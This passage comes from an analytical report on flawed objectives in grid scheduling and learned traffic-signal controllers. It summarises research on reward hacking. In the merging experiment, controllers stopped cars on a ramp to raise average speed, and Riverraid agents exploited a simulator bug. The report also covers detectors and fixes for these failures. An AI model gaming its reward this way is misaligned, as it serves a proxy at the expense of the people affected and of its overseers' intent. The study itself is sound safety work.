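Other kinds of capacity also fell short. Programmes that pay customers to use less power were counted as 1,847 MW, but more than a third of that was unavailable. About 1,870 MW of gas-fired capacity was missing, nearly half of it because gas plants produce less in hot weather.

The target used counted megawatts as a proxy for the ability to keep the lights on, and utilities could meet it with capacity that supplied little power at 7 pm. The monitor considers capacity planning the most significant part of the problem that California could act on, and recommended stricter requirements and ratings based on the evening hours. CAISO (2021) announced that its final analysis had confirmed extreme weather, capacity planning and market practices as major factors. Clean Coalition's *What CAISO didn’t tell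 you about the August blackouts* (2021) argues that the analysis played down more than 4,000 MW of exports. That figure is higher than the monitor's, perhaps because it includes exports backed by capacity.

CAISO changed both export rules on 5 September 2020. Exports without capacity contracts now pass the reliability check only if physical supply can support them, and exports that fail the check lose their priority over local demand. According to the monitor, contracted capacity was too small to cover demand that weekend, yet CAISO cut nobody off. The new rules reduced exports by up to 1,500 MW from the day-ahead market schedule, but demand was also below forecast, so it is unclear how much the new rules helped to prevent power cuts. Demand had also been below forecast in mid-August, when appeals from the governor and others helped keep it low enough to avoid further cuts.

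Since the penalties are part of the objective function, ranking unsupported exports above local customers was a misspecification, and CAISO corrected it three weeks after seeing its effect. Exports that pass the check still rank above local demand, but this is closer to a contested objective. A utility in Arizona that has bought power and made no other plans can reasonably expect to get it, though a household in Fresno might reasonably ask why its own grid operator cut it off first. The monitor wants all the operators in the West to agree to treat exports the same way.

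### Texas: when cutting power cuts the fuel supply

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled so many Texas power plants that supply would have fallen short of demand however customers were ranked. For more than two days an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable, nearly half the record winter demand on the state's main grid, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by staff of the federal energy regulator and the organisations that set reliability standards. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered 20,000 MW of cuts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021).

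When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid can collapse within minutes. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) describes the cuts as necessary to avoid this. Least-cost scheduling did not cause the shortage, because the same plants would have been frozen if the scheduling program had had any other objective.

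A utility sheds load by switching off circuits, each of which may serve thousands of customers. It keeps a list of circuits to leave on because they serve hospitals, water works or other critical customers. In 2021, many Texas gas facilities were on circuits missing from these lists. Wells, processing plants and the compressors that push gas through pipelines often need electricity, and gas-fired power stations need the gas, so some of the cuts reduced the supply of electricity as well as the demand for it.

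Suppose gas facilities use 1% of a region's electricity, and each megawatt they use keeps gas flowing to 30 MW of power stations. Cutting circuits at random then loses 0.3 MW of supply for every megawatt of demand it removes. To close a gap of 10,000 MW, the operator has to cut 10,000/(1 − 0.3), or about 14,300 MW. If the operator keeps the gas facilities powered, cutting 10,000 MW is enough. The same arithmetic applies to the contagion of fires, with *r* in place of 0.3.

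The true figure for Texas was probably lower than a count of gas facilities without power suggests. A well that has already frozen produces nothing with or without electricity, and gas already in pipelines and storage delays the effect. The loop also did not start the crisis, since ERCOT ordered cuts only after plants had begun to fail. But it resulted from a clear omission, because any utility would have changed its list if it had foreseen that it would black out its own fuel supply.

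In September, FERC (2021) announced that its staff had recommended mandatory cold-weather standards, among other changes. Texas had passed Senate Bill 3 earlier that year, which requires power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for winter weather. It also requires regulators to designate which gas facilities are critical so that utilities can keep supplying them with electricity.

### Who goes dark

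Protecting critical circuits means longer power cuts for everyone else. In a rotating power cut, a utility switches circuits off in turn, and the fewer circuits it can include, the longer each one must stay off. Suppose a utility must cut 30% of its demand around the clock, which is close to what Texas faced at the worst point.

| Share of demand on exempt circuits | Hours without power per day on the other circuits |
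|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 |
| 25% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 14.4 |
| 70% | 24 |

At 70%, the utility can no longer rotate the cuts. Every circuit it may switch off has to stay off until the shortage ends, while the rest of the city never loses power. Utilities can reach high percentages unintentionally because they also reserve some circuits for automatic switches that cut demand if the frequency falls suddenly. Cuts that were supposed to rotate can then last for days on some streets while office towers a few miles away still have power.

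The exemption covers everyone on the circuit. If a hospital uses a tenth of the power on its circuit, the homes and shops that use the other nine-tenths keep their power only because of where they are. Households far from a hospital or fire station are more likely to be on a circuit that the utility can cut. If a city's poor or minority neighbourhoods have fewer of these facilities, they will lose power for longer, even though nobody chose them for the cuts. As with New York's fire companies, the data are neutral only in that they leave out race and income.

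To test this in a particular city, researchers would compare neighbourhoods with the same share of exempt circuits but different income levels. If the gap in outages disappears, the exemptions caused it; otherwise, the utility's choices among the other circuits need explaining. A raw comparison of rich and poor areas cannot separate the effects of exemptions from those of the utility's choices, and it can also miss that some outages come from damage to local lines, regardless of the operator's orders.

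Even cuts of equal length would harm some people more than others. A night without power is unpleasant in a well-insulated house, but it can be fatal in a draughty flat with electric heating or for somebody who depends on a breathing machine. An objective that counts only megawatts omits these differences, much as one that counts only vehicle delay omits pedestrians. Utilities could weight circuits by the number of vulnerable people on them, but protecting those circuits would lengthen the cuts elsewhere.

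Installing more switches avoids some of the conflict, because a utility can then keep the hospital on and include its neighbours in the rotation. In the example, if exempt circuits carry half of demand but critical customers account for only 10%, separating them would reduce the time without power for customers already in the rotation from 14.4 hours a day to 8. A limit on consecutive hours, like Minnesota's four-minute limit at ramp meters, would also keep the outages from falling on the same people, but only if enough circuits are available to take the next turn. Adding gas facilities to the list of critical customers helps with the fuel problem but leaves fewer circuits to rotate, which makes the fairness problem slightly worse unless utilities install the switches too.

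### Spain and Portugal: too much voltage

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, a mild day with plenty of power available, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some in Spain for up to 16 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout caused by excess voltage. The panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators. Its leaders came from operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected, but the Spanish and Portuguese operators also had seats.

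Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Operators control it with reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment on the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

Spain's electricity market chooses plants mainly by price, so on a sunny spring day it selects a lot of solar and wind. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, then adds conventional plants under a procedure for "technical restrictions", so that enough large generators are running to steady the grid. Red Eléctrica therefore applies voltage control as a constraint after the market has minimised cost.

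Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the panel's 472-page report in detail. In the half-hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. At 12:32 the grid looked settled again.

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
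|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large solar and wind plants reduce their output | About 500 |
| From 12:32:00 | Small solar and wind plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |

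Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not respond to the voltage. If they absorbed 0.2 units for each megawatt, for example, losing 500 MW of output would also remove 100 units of absorption, just as the voltage was rising. The higher voltage caused other plants to disconnect, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further.

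The emergency systems worked as designed but could not stop the 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal. They cut off customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response when supply is short. But cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The designers had used frequency as a proxy for danger and had not prepared for a collapse that started with rising voltage.

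### Schedule, limits or plants?

Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its schedule was adequate because the plants it had added were enough to control the voltage, and that some generators did not do what the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute that serves the power industry, points out that the number of large conventional generators running that day was a record low. Each argument suits the party behind it, since Red Eléctrica drew up the schedule and two big Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the EPRI review.

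The expert panel's findings give some support to both. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than the required 75% of the time. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK Energy Research Centre, some of the plants hired to control voltage underperformed, perhaps critically. But the panel's simulations show that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and more plants were one way to get it.

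Suppose the grid needed 1,000 units of absorption, and Red Eléctrica scheduled ten plants that should each have provided 100 but provided only 70, for a total of 700. Full compliance by the ten plants would have prevented the collapse, and so would scheduling 15 plants that each provided 70. Changing one factor at a time identifies both the plants' noncompliance and the scheduling of too few plants as causes, but cannot rank them. Enforcing the rules would have been cheaper, since Spain would otherwise have to pay for five extra plants on every such day.

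Outsiders will find it hard to check how individual plants behaved. The Spanish government asked 67 companies and other participants for permission to publish their data, but only one had agreed by the time the *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) was released.

The rules themselves were also weak, because a generator could comply with them and still be of little use in an emergency. The 75% rule allowed a generator to miss its target a quarter of the time, yet the cascade lasted less than 90 seconds. The rule also did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target.

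Spain also let the voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts at times, whereas the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the highest permitted voltage was at most five kilovolts below the level at which they could disconnect. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A 420 limit would not have triggered an alarm at 12:32, because the voltage had settled below 420 by then, but it might have made planners keep more absorption available beforehand.

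Shunt reactors could have provided some of it. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. They had to switch these back on by hand and did not have time to do so.

In its own report, which the Czech site TZB-info hosts in English, Red Eléctrica adds that the event went beyond N-1, the usual standard for grid planning. N-1 requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component, such as one line or one large plant. A series of disconnections is a harder test, as Red Eléctrica says, but N-1 covers only failures that come one at a time, and on 28 April each failure made the next more likely. A schedule can therefore fully satisfy N-1 and still be vulnerable to cascading failures.

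Minimising cost mattered in Spain mainly because a program with that objective does no more than its constraints require. A program that minimised emissions would have run even fewer conventional plants unless the voltage rules required them. The more direct causes of the blackout were constraints that did not cover a fast rise in voltage and the wrong prediction that plants would respond as the rules required. Prices may have contributed to a lesser extent, because voltage can move quickly when plants change output together in response to a new market schedule. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

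On 12 June 2025 Spain revised its voltage control rule, Operational Procedure 7.4, to let renewable plants take part. Solar industry groups cited by pv Europe say the law did not allow this before the blackout. EPRI (2025) noted that Spain already required many of these plants to be capable of controlling voltage, so in many cases the rules left existing equipment unused. In its voluntary recommendations, the panel calls for plants to respond to voltage wherever possible, for shunt reactors to switch on automatically and for Spain to keep strictly to the 420-kilovolt limit.

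## Experiments with wrongly specified objectives in learned traffic controllers, 2020–2026

The scheduling programs that grid operators use rely on equations that engineers wrote in advance, while a newer kind of controller learns how to act from experience. Researchers have tested these learned controllers widely on simulated traffic, where they can deliberately supply a flawed objective and measure the harm without delaying real travelers.

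### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the controller observes the traffic, takes an action such as switching a light, and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

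Suppose the reward is minus the number of people waiting, and each step counts 5% less than the one before it. If the light stays green for the main street, 10 people wait now, and the controller estimates a total reward of −100 from the next step onwards. If it switches, 14 people wait now, but the estimated later total is −90. Staying is worth −10 − 0.95 × 100 = −105 and switching is worth −14 − 0.95 × 90 = −99.5, so the controller switches. The estimates of later reward come from earlier trials, and training corrects errors in them.

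Better optimisation can make a flawed reward more harmful. A small neural network with little training tends to find the obvious ways of raising its reward, which are mostly the ones the engineer intended. A stronger controller searches more widely, so it is more likely to find an unintended method that scores higher.

### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, first presented in 2020, people value several attributes and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The controller's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the controller settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the controller could still give up a little of it for more of the included ones.

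Their main theorem is that the total value to people eventually falls below any given level, regardless of which attributes the objective includes or how the controller searches. The theorem requires that an omitted attribute can fall low enough, and that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, so that no trade between attributes stays worthwhile forever.

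Suppose a signal gives drivers a convenience score *x* and pedestrians a score *y*, and both count equally. Zero is only a reference point, so *y* can be negative. Each further gain for drivers costs pedestrians more than the last:

*y* = 10 − *x*²/10

The controller's objective is *x* alone, and *x* starts at 2.

| Drivers' score | Pedestrians' score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
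| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

At first the flawed objective raises the total, so an engineer who checked it when *x* was 5 would have seen an improvement. After that, each point gained for drivers lowers the pedestrians' score by more than a point, but the controller keeps raising the drivers' score. The final total depends on how low the pedestrians' score can go. If a rule about walk signals keeps that score at zero or above, the total ends at 10, slightly worse than at the start. If it can fall to −30, the total ends at −10.

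The omission does harm overall only because pedestrians lose more for each additional point drivers gain. If pedestrians always lost half a point for each point drivers gained, the total would keep growing, although pedestrians would still be worse off.

One remedy is to forbid the controller to change anything its objective leaves out, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But in the example this would stop the controller from doing anything, because drivers can gain only at pedestrians' expense. In a real city, nobody could list everything that has to stay the same.

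Another remedy is to revise the objective while the controller runs. People could let it raise *x* to 5 and then stop it or give it a new aim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the controller wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several works on limiting how hard a system optimises.

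### Nine flawed rewards

The theorem covers only what happens in the limit, so it does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in four simulated environments. In the first, the controller drives a few automated cars among human drivers. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules each day during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

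In "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including road traffic. For each environment, they chose a "true" reward and one or more flawed substitutes, with nine substitutes in all. They trained controllers on the substitutes and scored them on the true reward. They sorted the flaws into three types. A reward with wrong weights covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with the wrong concept uses a different measure for the same idea, such as speed instead of travel time. A reward with the wrong scope uses a sensible measure over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitored speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

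| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Weights | No |
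| COVID | No political cost | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes |

When Pan and colleagues used larger networks, only one of the four rewards with wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four based on wrong concepts. Nine cases are too few to support a general rule, and network size was not the only kind of capability that mattered. In Riverraid, the wrong weights did no harm as networks grew but lowered the true reward when training lasted longer. In traffic, letting the controller choose accelerations more finely left the flawed reward about the same but reduced the true one.

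Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on how the researchers chose to define the true reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restricting people before they see any danger is politically damaging, though an epidemiologist might consider it good policy.

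The glucose case is even more debatable. The controller reduced the patient's health risk, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Later researchers used the same simulator but made health the true reward and cost the flawed one. In this report's terms, both cases are closer to contested objectives than to proxy failures.

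### The cars that stopped merging

The traffic experiment is harder to dispute, since few people want to be stopped on a ramp. Pan and colleagues simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can while keeping their distance from the car in front. The rest were automated, and a neural network controlled their acceleration using their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind.

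Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to control automated cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the training reward used average speed instead of commute time. Smaller networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commute time because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

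Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and everyone has six kilometres to go. If the last car merges, all 21 travel at 90 km/h and take four minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 120 km/h and take three minutes, and the average speed rises to 114 km/h. But if the stopped car waits for an hour before driving on, the average trip takes about 5.9 minutes. The average travel time keeps rising as the car waits, but the average speed does not fall, because a stopped car counts as a single zero however long it waits. If the wait is shorter than about 20 minutes, blocking the ramp reduces the average travel time, so a short test could miss the problem.

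Once the neural network passed a certain size, the cars abruptly switched from merging to stopping, and the flawed reward rose sharply while the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Tests on smaller networks alone would have given an engineer little warning of it.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. For the speed reward, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. Three detectors gave a bad controller a higher anomaly score than a good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks used to test them.

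### Staying close to ordinary driving

Average speed is a reasonable goal for a highway under normal conditions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that when cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. This correlation no longer holds when a controller parks cars on a ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the rewards for speed and for short commutes at the merge, but they measured it on controllers trained for speed, so the findings are compatible.

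Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to define when a reward has failed. They start from a "base policy", such as ordinary driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy has failed if a controller trained on it earns less true reward than the base policy. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the controller spends time in situations that are rare under the base policy. They prove that:

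true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)]

Gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. *r* is the correlation under the base policy, and *χ*² measures how much the time spent in each situation has changed.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a new controller raises average speed by one standard deviation. The share of time that cars are stationary on the ramp rises from 1% in ordinary driving to 11% under the new controller, and nothing else changes. *χ*² is then about 1, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the share rises to 21% instead, *χ*² is about 4 and the guaranteed gain is −0.26, so the higher speed no longer shows that anyone is better off.

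Their main results on the merge use total commute time with a minus sign, in thousands, so higher is better:

| Controller | True reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Measured by the true reward, training to maximise speed gave results about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With the penalty, training on the same flawed reward achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by checking the true reward, which a city that needed a proxy might be unable to do.

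Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original program still reached some situations that the base policy never did, because the part that estimates a situation's rarity had too little training. Training that part for longer made this much less common.

Liu and colleagues also trained controllers against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their guarantee is tighter, rising from 0.5 to about 0.74 in the first example above. When they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at random for the traffic task, their main method scored higher on average than the earlier one and varied less, across a wide range of correlations. But someone still has to assume a correlation. They chose 0.3 for traffic, which would cut the guaranteed gain in the example to about 0.2.

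Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward. Their program trains a controller on the flawed reward and pairs its runs with those of a reference controller. A judge picks the better run in each pair. The program uses these choices to learn a correction, which mainly lowers rewards that were too high, and then retrains the controller with it. This is similar to the regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

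On the merge task, the method performed about as well as the best alternative, which learned a reward from scratch. The judge was a program that had access to the true reward and made some random errors. Real residents might disagree about which run was better, and the method provides no way to decide whose preference should count.

Penalties for unusual behaviour, which keep a controller close to a city's existing signals, also limit how much it can improve if those signals are badly timed. In the tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the reference controllers were not good enough for such penalties to work well, but their method could still learn from the comparison.

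### Rewards that count people

All these experiments compare a flawed reward with one that the researchers treat as correct, but researchers who train signal controllers for practical use have to decide what the correct reward is. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of learned control at several junctions and found that only two counted travellers outside vehicles. About a quarter of the studies rewarded only short vehicle queues. Most of this research therefore leaves out the same travellers as Webster's 1958 formula, while using a much stronger optimiser.

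Zhang and colleagues used a commercial traffic simulator to train a controller for three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. The reward at each moment was minus the number of people delayed, meaning everyone in a car or bus moving slower than 5 km/h and every pedestrian waiting to cross.

The controller plans half a signal cycle at a time. One shared decision sets the total length of the next two phases, from 30 to 70 seconds, and a separate decision at each junction divides that time between the two phases. The 41 possible durations and 49 possible divisions at each junction give about 4.8 million combinations. Scoring each decision separately reduces this to 188 options, which makes learning practical.

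The table compares it in two of the seven test scenarios with fixed timings from Webster's formula and with CMRM, another learned controller.

| Scenario | Controller | Delay per traveller (s) | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | Webster's formula | 138 | 166 | 317 |
| Off-peak | CMRM | 126 | 156 | 46 |
| Off-peak | Counts delayed people | 87 | 98 | 77 |
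| Rush hour | Webster's formula | 160 | 311 | 304 |
| Rush hour | CMRM | 143 | 238 | 57 |
| Rush hour | Counts delayed people | 101 | 134 | 72 |

Counting people reduced delay per traveller by about 37% compared with fixed timings from Webster's formula, and vehicles benefited too. But the fixed timings seem to be a weak baseline, because pedestrians waited more than five minutes on average under them. That is far longer than a normal signal cycle, so either pedestrians had to cross several times or something in the set-up delayed them. The new method's 12% advantage over the best competing learned method, found in both scenarios, is probably a better measure of what it adds.

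Off-peak, pedestrians waited about half a minute longer under the learned controller than under CMRM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the controller favoured vehicles because many more people were in vehicles than on foot. Although the paper's title refers to equity, the reward adds up delay, so one person who waits five minutes counts the same as five people who wait one minute each. The reward has no limit on waiting like the one Minnesota placed on its ramp meters. The 5 km/h threshold is also a proxy, and a controller could in principle satisfy it by keeping cars crawling at 6 km/h. Zhang and colleagues do not report this, but it would be worth checking before training a stronger controller on the same reward.

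### What fairness costs in delay

In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the longest waits by modifying a program that imitates SCOOT and SCATS. Because the program does not use reinforcement learning, it may be easier for cities to adopt. One version divides green time partly according to how long vehicles on the other approaches have been waiting, and penalises very long waits steeply. Another shortens a green when a vehicle that has just arrived at a red would otherwise face a long wait, then restores the lost green time in the next cycle.

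The simulations covered five junctions on a main road in Esslingen, Germany, with 20 runs per method. In the main results, the first version reduced average delay from 127 to 114 seconds and the longest delay from 878 to 852. The second version reduced the longest delay to 808 seconds and left the average almost unchanged, at 129. By these figures, fairness adds little or nothing to average delay.

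A second set of figures in the same paper, grouped by the road vehicles started on, shows the opposite. For vehicles from the main road, the average delay rises from 135 seconds to 143 with the first version and 169 with the second. For those from side roads, it rises from 141 seconds to 144 and 167, respectively. The longest delay under the second version is more than 1,000 seconds in both groups, compared with about 650 under the original program. The two sets cannot both describe the same runs, so the paper does not establish how the changes affect delays. Riehl and colleagues have published their code, so others could rerun it to find out. Neither set includes pedestrians.

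Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, studied 18 junctions in Colorado Springs in a simulation where automated cars take the place of traffic lights. Near a junction, each automated car decides whether to stop or go, and human drivers behind it have to follow. The reward has three main parts:

reward = own queue's progress − 0.2 × unevenness of queues − 0.5 × risk of conflict

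The unevenness is the variance of the queue lengths on the eight approaches, so it penalizes a controller that neglects a quiet side street. Used alone, it would rank eight queues of 20 cars (variance 0) above one queue of eight cars and seven empty approaches (variance 7). The reward for clearing a car's own queue is meant to prevent this.

Islam and Li measured neglect as the longest continuous period in which the average wait on some approach exceeded 60 seconds. They compared the new method with ordinary traffic lights and with an earlier learned method without a fairness term.

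| Method | Share of cars automated | Average wait (s) | Longest neglect (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 0% | 7.09 | 500 |
| Earlier learned method | 40% | 6.42 | 437 |
| New method | 40% | 5.69 | 243 |
| New method with routing | 40% | 5.85 | 281 |
| New method | 90% | 3.71 | 140 |
| New method with routing | 90% | 3.34 | 70 |

The routing in the table sends automated cars towards junctions that are short of them. It improved every measure shown when 90% of cars were automated, but at 40% it raised the average wait by 3% and worsened neglect, apparently because moving the few automated cars to one junction left others without any.

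Safety also improved, though mainly when most cars were automated. When 90% of cars were automated, the built-in safety system overrode 2.9% of the new method's decisions to go, compared with 20.6% of the earlier method's. When 40% were automated, it overrode 15.7% and 16.5%, respectively.

Average waiting time was no longer under the new method than under either alternative. Islam and Li argue that fairness helped efficiency, because neglected queues can grow until they block other traffic. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the new method also has better information about conflicts than the earlier one, which could have shortened waits enough to hide any delay caused by fairness. Measuring that delay would require training the new method twice, with and without the unevenness penalty, and changing nothing else.

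### From the simulator to the street

All of these results come from simulations rather than real roads. Zhang and colleagues note that most research relies on a few simulators. Of the 44 studies they reviewed, 25 used SUMO and ten used CityFlow. If SUMO misrepresents how drivers behave, more than half of those studies may share the error.

A learned controller can also benefit from a simulator's mistakes. Some of the Riverraid controllers exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level while the game continued, so they earned reward for surviving without flying. A traffic controller might depend on simulated drivers braking more smoothly than real ones, and its advantage would then shrink outside the simulator. Correcting the reward would not help, because the error would be in the simulator's model of drivers.

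Simulations also cover short periods and leave out slower changes in behavior. Islam and Li measured traffic for 500 seconds, so their figure of 500 for traffic lights shows only that some approach was neglected throughout that period. Riehl and colleagues used demand from one afternoon. Neither study allowed for people responding over months by driving more or moving house.

The merging experiment probably exaggerates the harm a city would suffer. Real passengers would complain or get out long before an hour had passed, and real signals usually have limits that a controller cannot override. In the Melbourne simulation, every green lasts at least ten seconds and two phases together last at most 70, so the controller cannot hold anyone at a red light forever. In terms of the theorem, such limits keep what the objective leaves out from falling below a minimum. The figure of 25 times worse than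 ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence about real roads.

The flaw is likely to carry over to real streets, because it follows from the arithmetic of averaging speeds and does not depend on how simulated people drive. Cities have made a similar mistake without machine learning, as when the Minneapolis ramp meters held drivers back for more than 20 minutes to keep the freeway moving. A simulator can therefore be a good place to look for flaws in a reward, even if it is a poor guide to how much time a controller will save. Such a test is only useful if it measures the effects on travellers whom the reward ignores. Many simulations leave out pedestrians and side streets, so a controller could serve them badly without anyone noticing until it was in use.

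## AI control of traffic signals across whole districts, 2016–2026

While researchers tested learned controllers in simulators, several cities connected AI software to real traffic lights. By December 2026 Shanghai was using it at more than 1,800 junctions. Cities typically report that vehicles move 10% to 20% faster, but they have published too little to show how much of the increase the software caused.

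### From City Brain to AI agents

Hangzhou and the technology company Alibaba launched City Brain in 2016 to pool the city's traffic data and use them to adjust signals. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Guo and Leong, 2025) assesses it under four headings: collecting data, connecting them, analysing them and responding. Later systems do the same four jobs.

Google announced Green Light in 2023. It only suggests new signal timings, based on driving data from Google Maps, and a city's engineers decide whether to adopt them. Google reported early reductions of up to 30% in stops and up to 10% in emissions at junctions, but these are best cases, not averages.

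Shanghai's traffic police began testing a large AI model in March 2025. According to a newspaper report on their announcement (杨, 2026), they taught it the basics of traffic management, then had experienced officers correct it. An early version flagged cars yielding to pedestrians as congestion, an error that, if uncorrected, might have led the model to try to eliminate stops that drivers are supposed to make. The police collected more than 6,000 types of situation in which vehicles get stuck at a junction, and five rounds of retraining raised the accuracy of its alerts from 84.4% to 96.7%.

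The first version could only adjust signals. By July 2026 the police were using what they call an AI agent, which can also propose changes to lanes and to how signals are grouped across an area, according to *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a report from 新华社, China's state news agency.

### One Shanghai junction, step by step

*上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (周, 2026) gives the fullest public description of the agent at work. It covers Wujiaochang, a shopping district next to two universities, where the police began using the agent in May 2026. About 125,000 motor vehicles pass through the district each day, along with couriers handling some 42,000 deliveries.

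The agent uses cameras and other sensors, of which the police have installed more than 7,200 across the city. It found that two neighbouring junctions on Songhu Road were regularly jammed and that the one at Zhengtong Road slowed traffic in the area the most. Video analysis showed two causes of the congestion. The cycle lane was too narrow, so cyclists spilled out among the cars. Cars turning left into Songhu Road also met a red light at the next junction, and because the block was short, the queue soon reached back into the junction they had just left.

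The agent recommended widening the cycle lane, holding back right-turning cars when many cyclists were waiting, and coordinating the signals along Songhu Road. The police reviewed the options and set the plan. The downstream junction now starts to clear its queue 12 seconds before the upstream one releases more cars. A red light for right-turning cars, usually off, comes on when the line of cyclists grows long.

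People decided on the new lanes and the overall plan, while the right-turn light responds to the queue without anyone approving each change. 杨 reports that elsewhere in the city, new timing plans that once took one or two weeks to put into effect now go out in real time. The police have not said publicly how much a plan can differ from the previous one before an officer must approve it, or exactly what the program minimises.

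The Wujiaochang plan takes account of people outside cars. It makes drivers wait so that cyclists can go first, which would serve no purpose if the only goal were to reduce vehicle delay. One courier said he used to wait through two red lights there and had delivered several orders late as a result.

### Advice and direct control in Beijing

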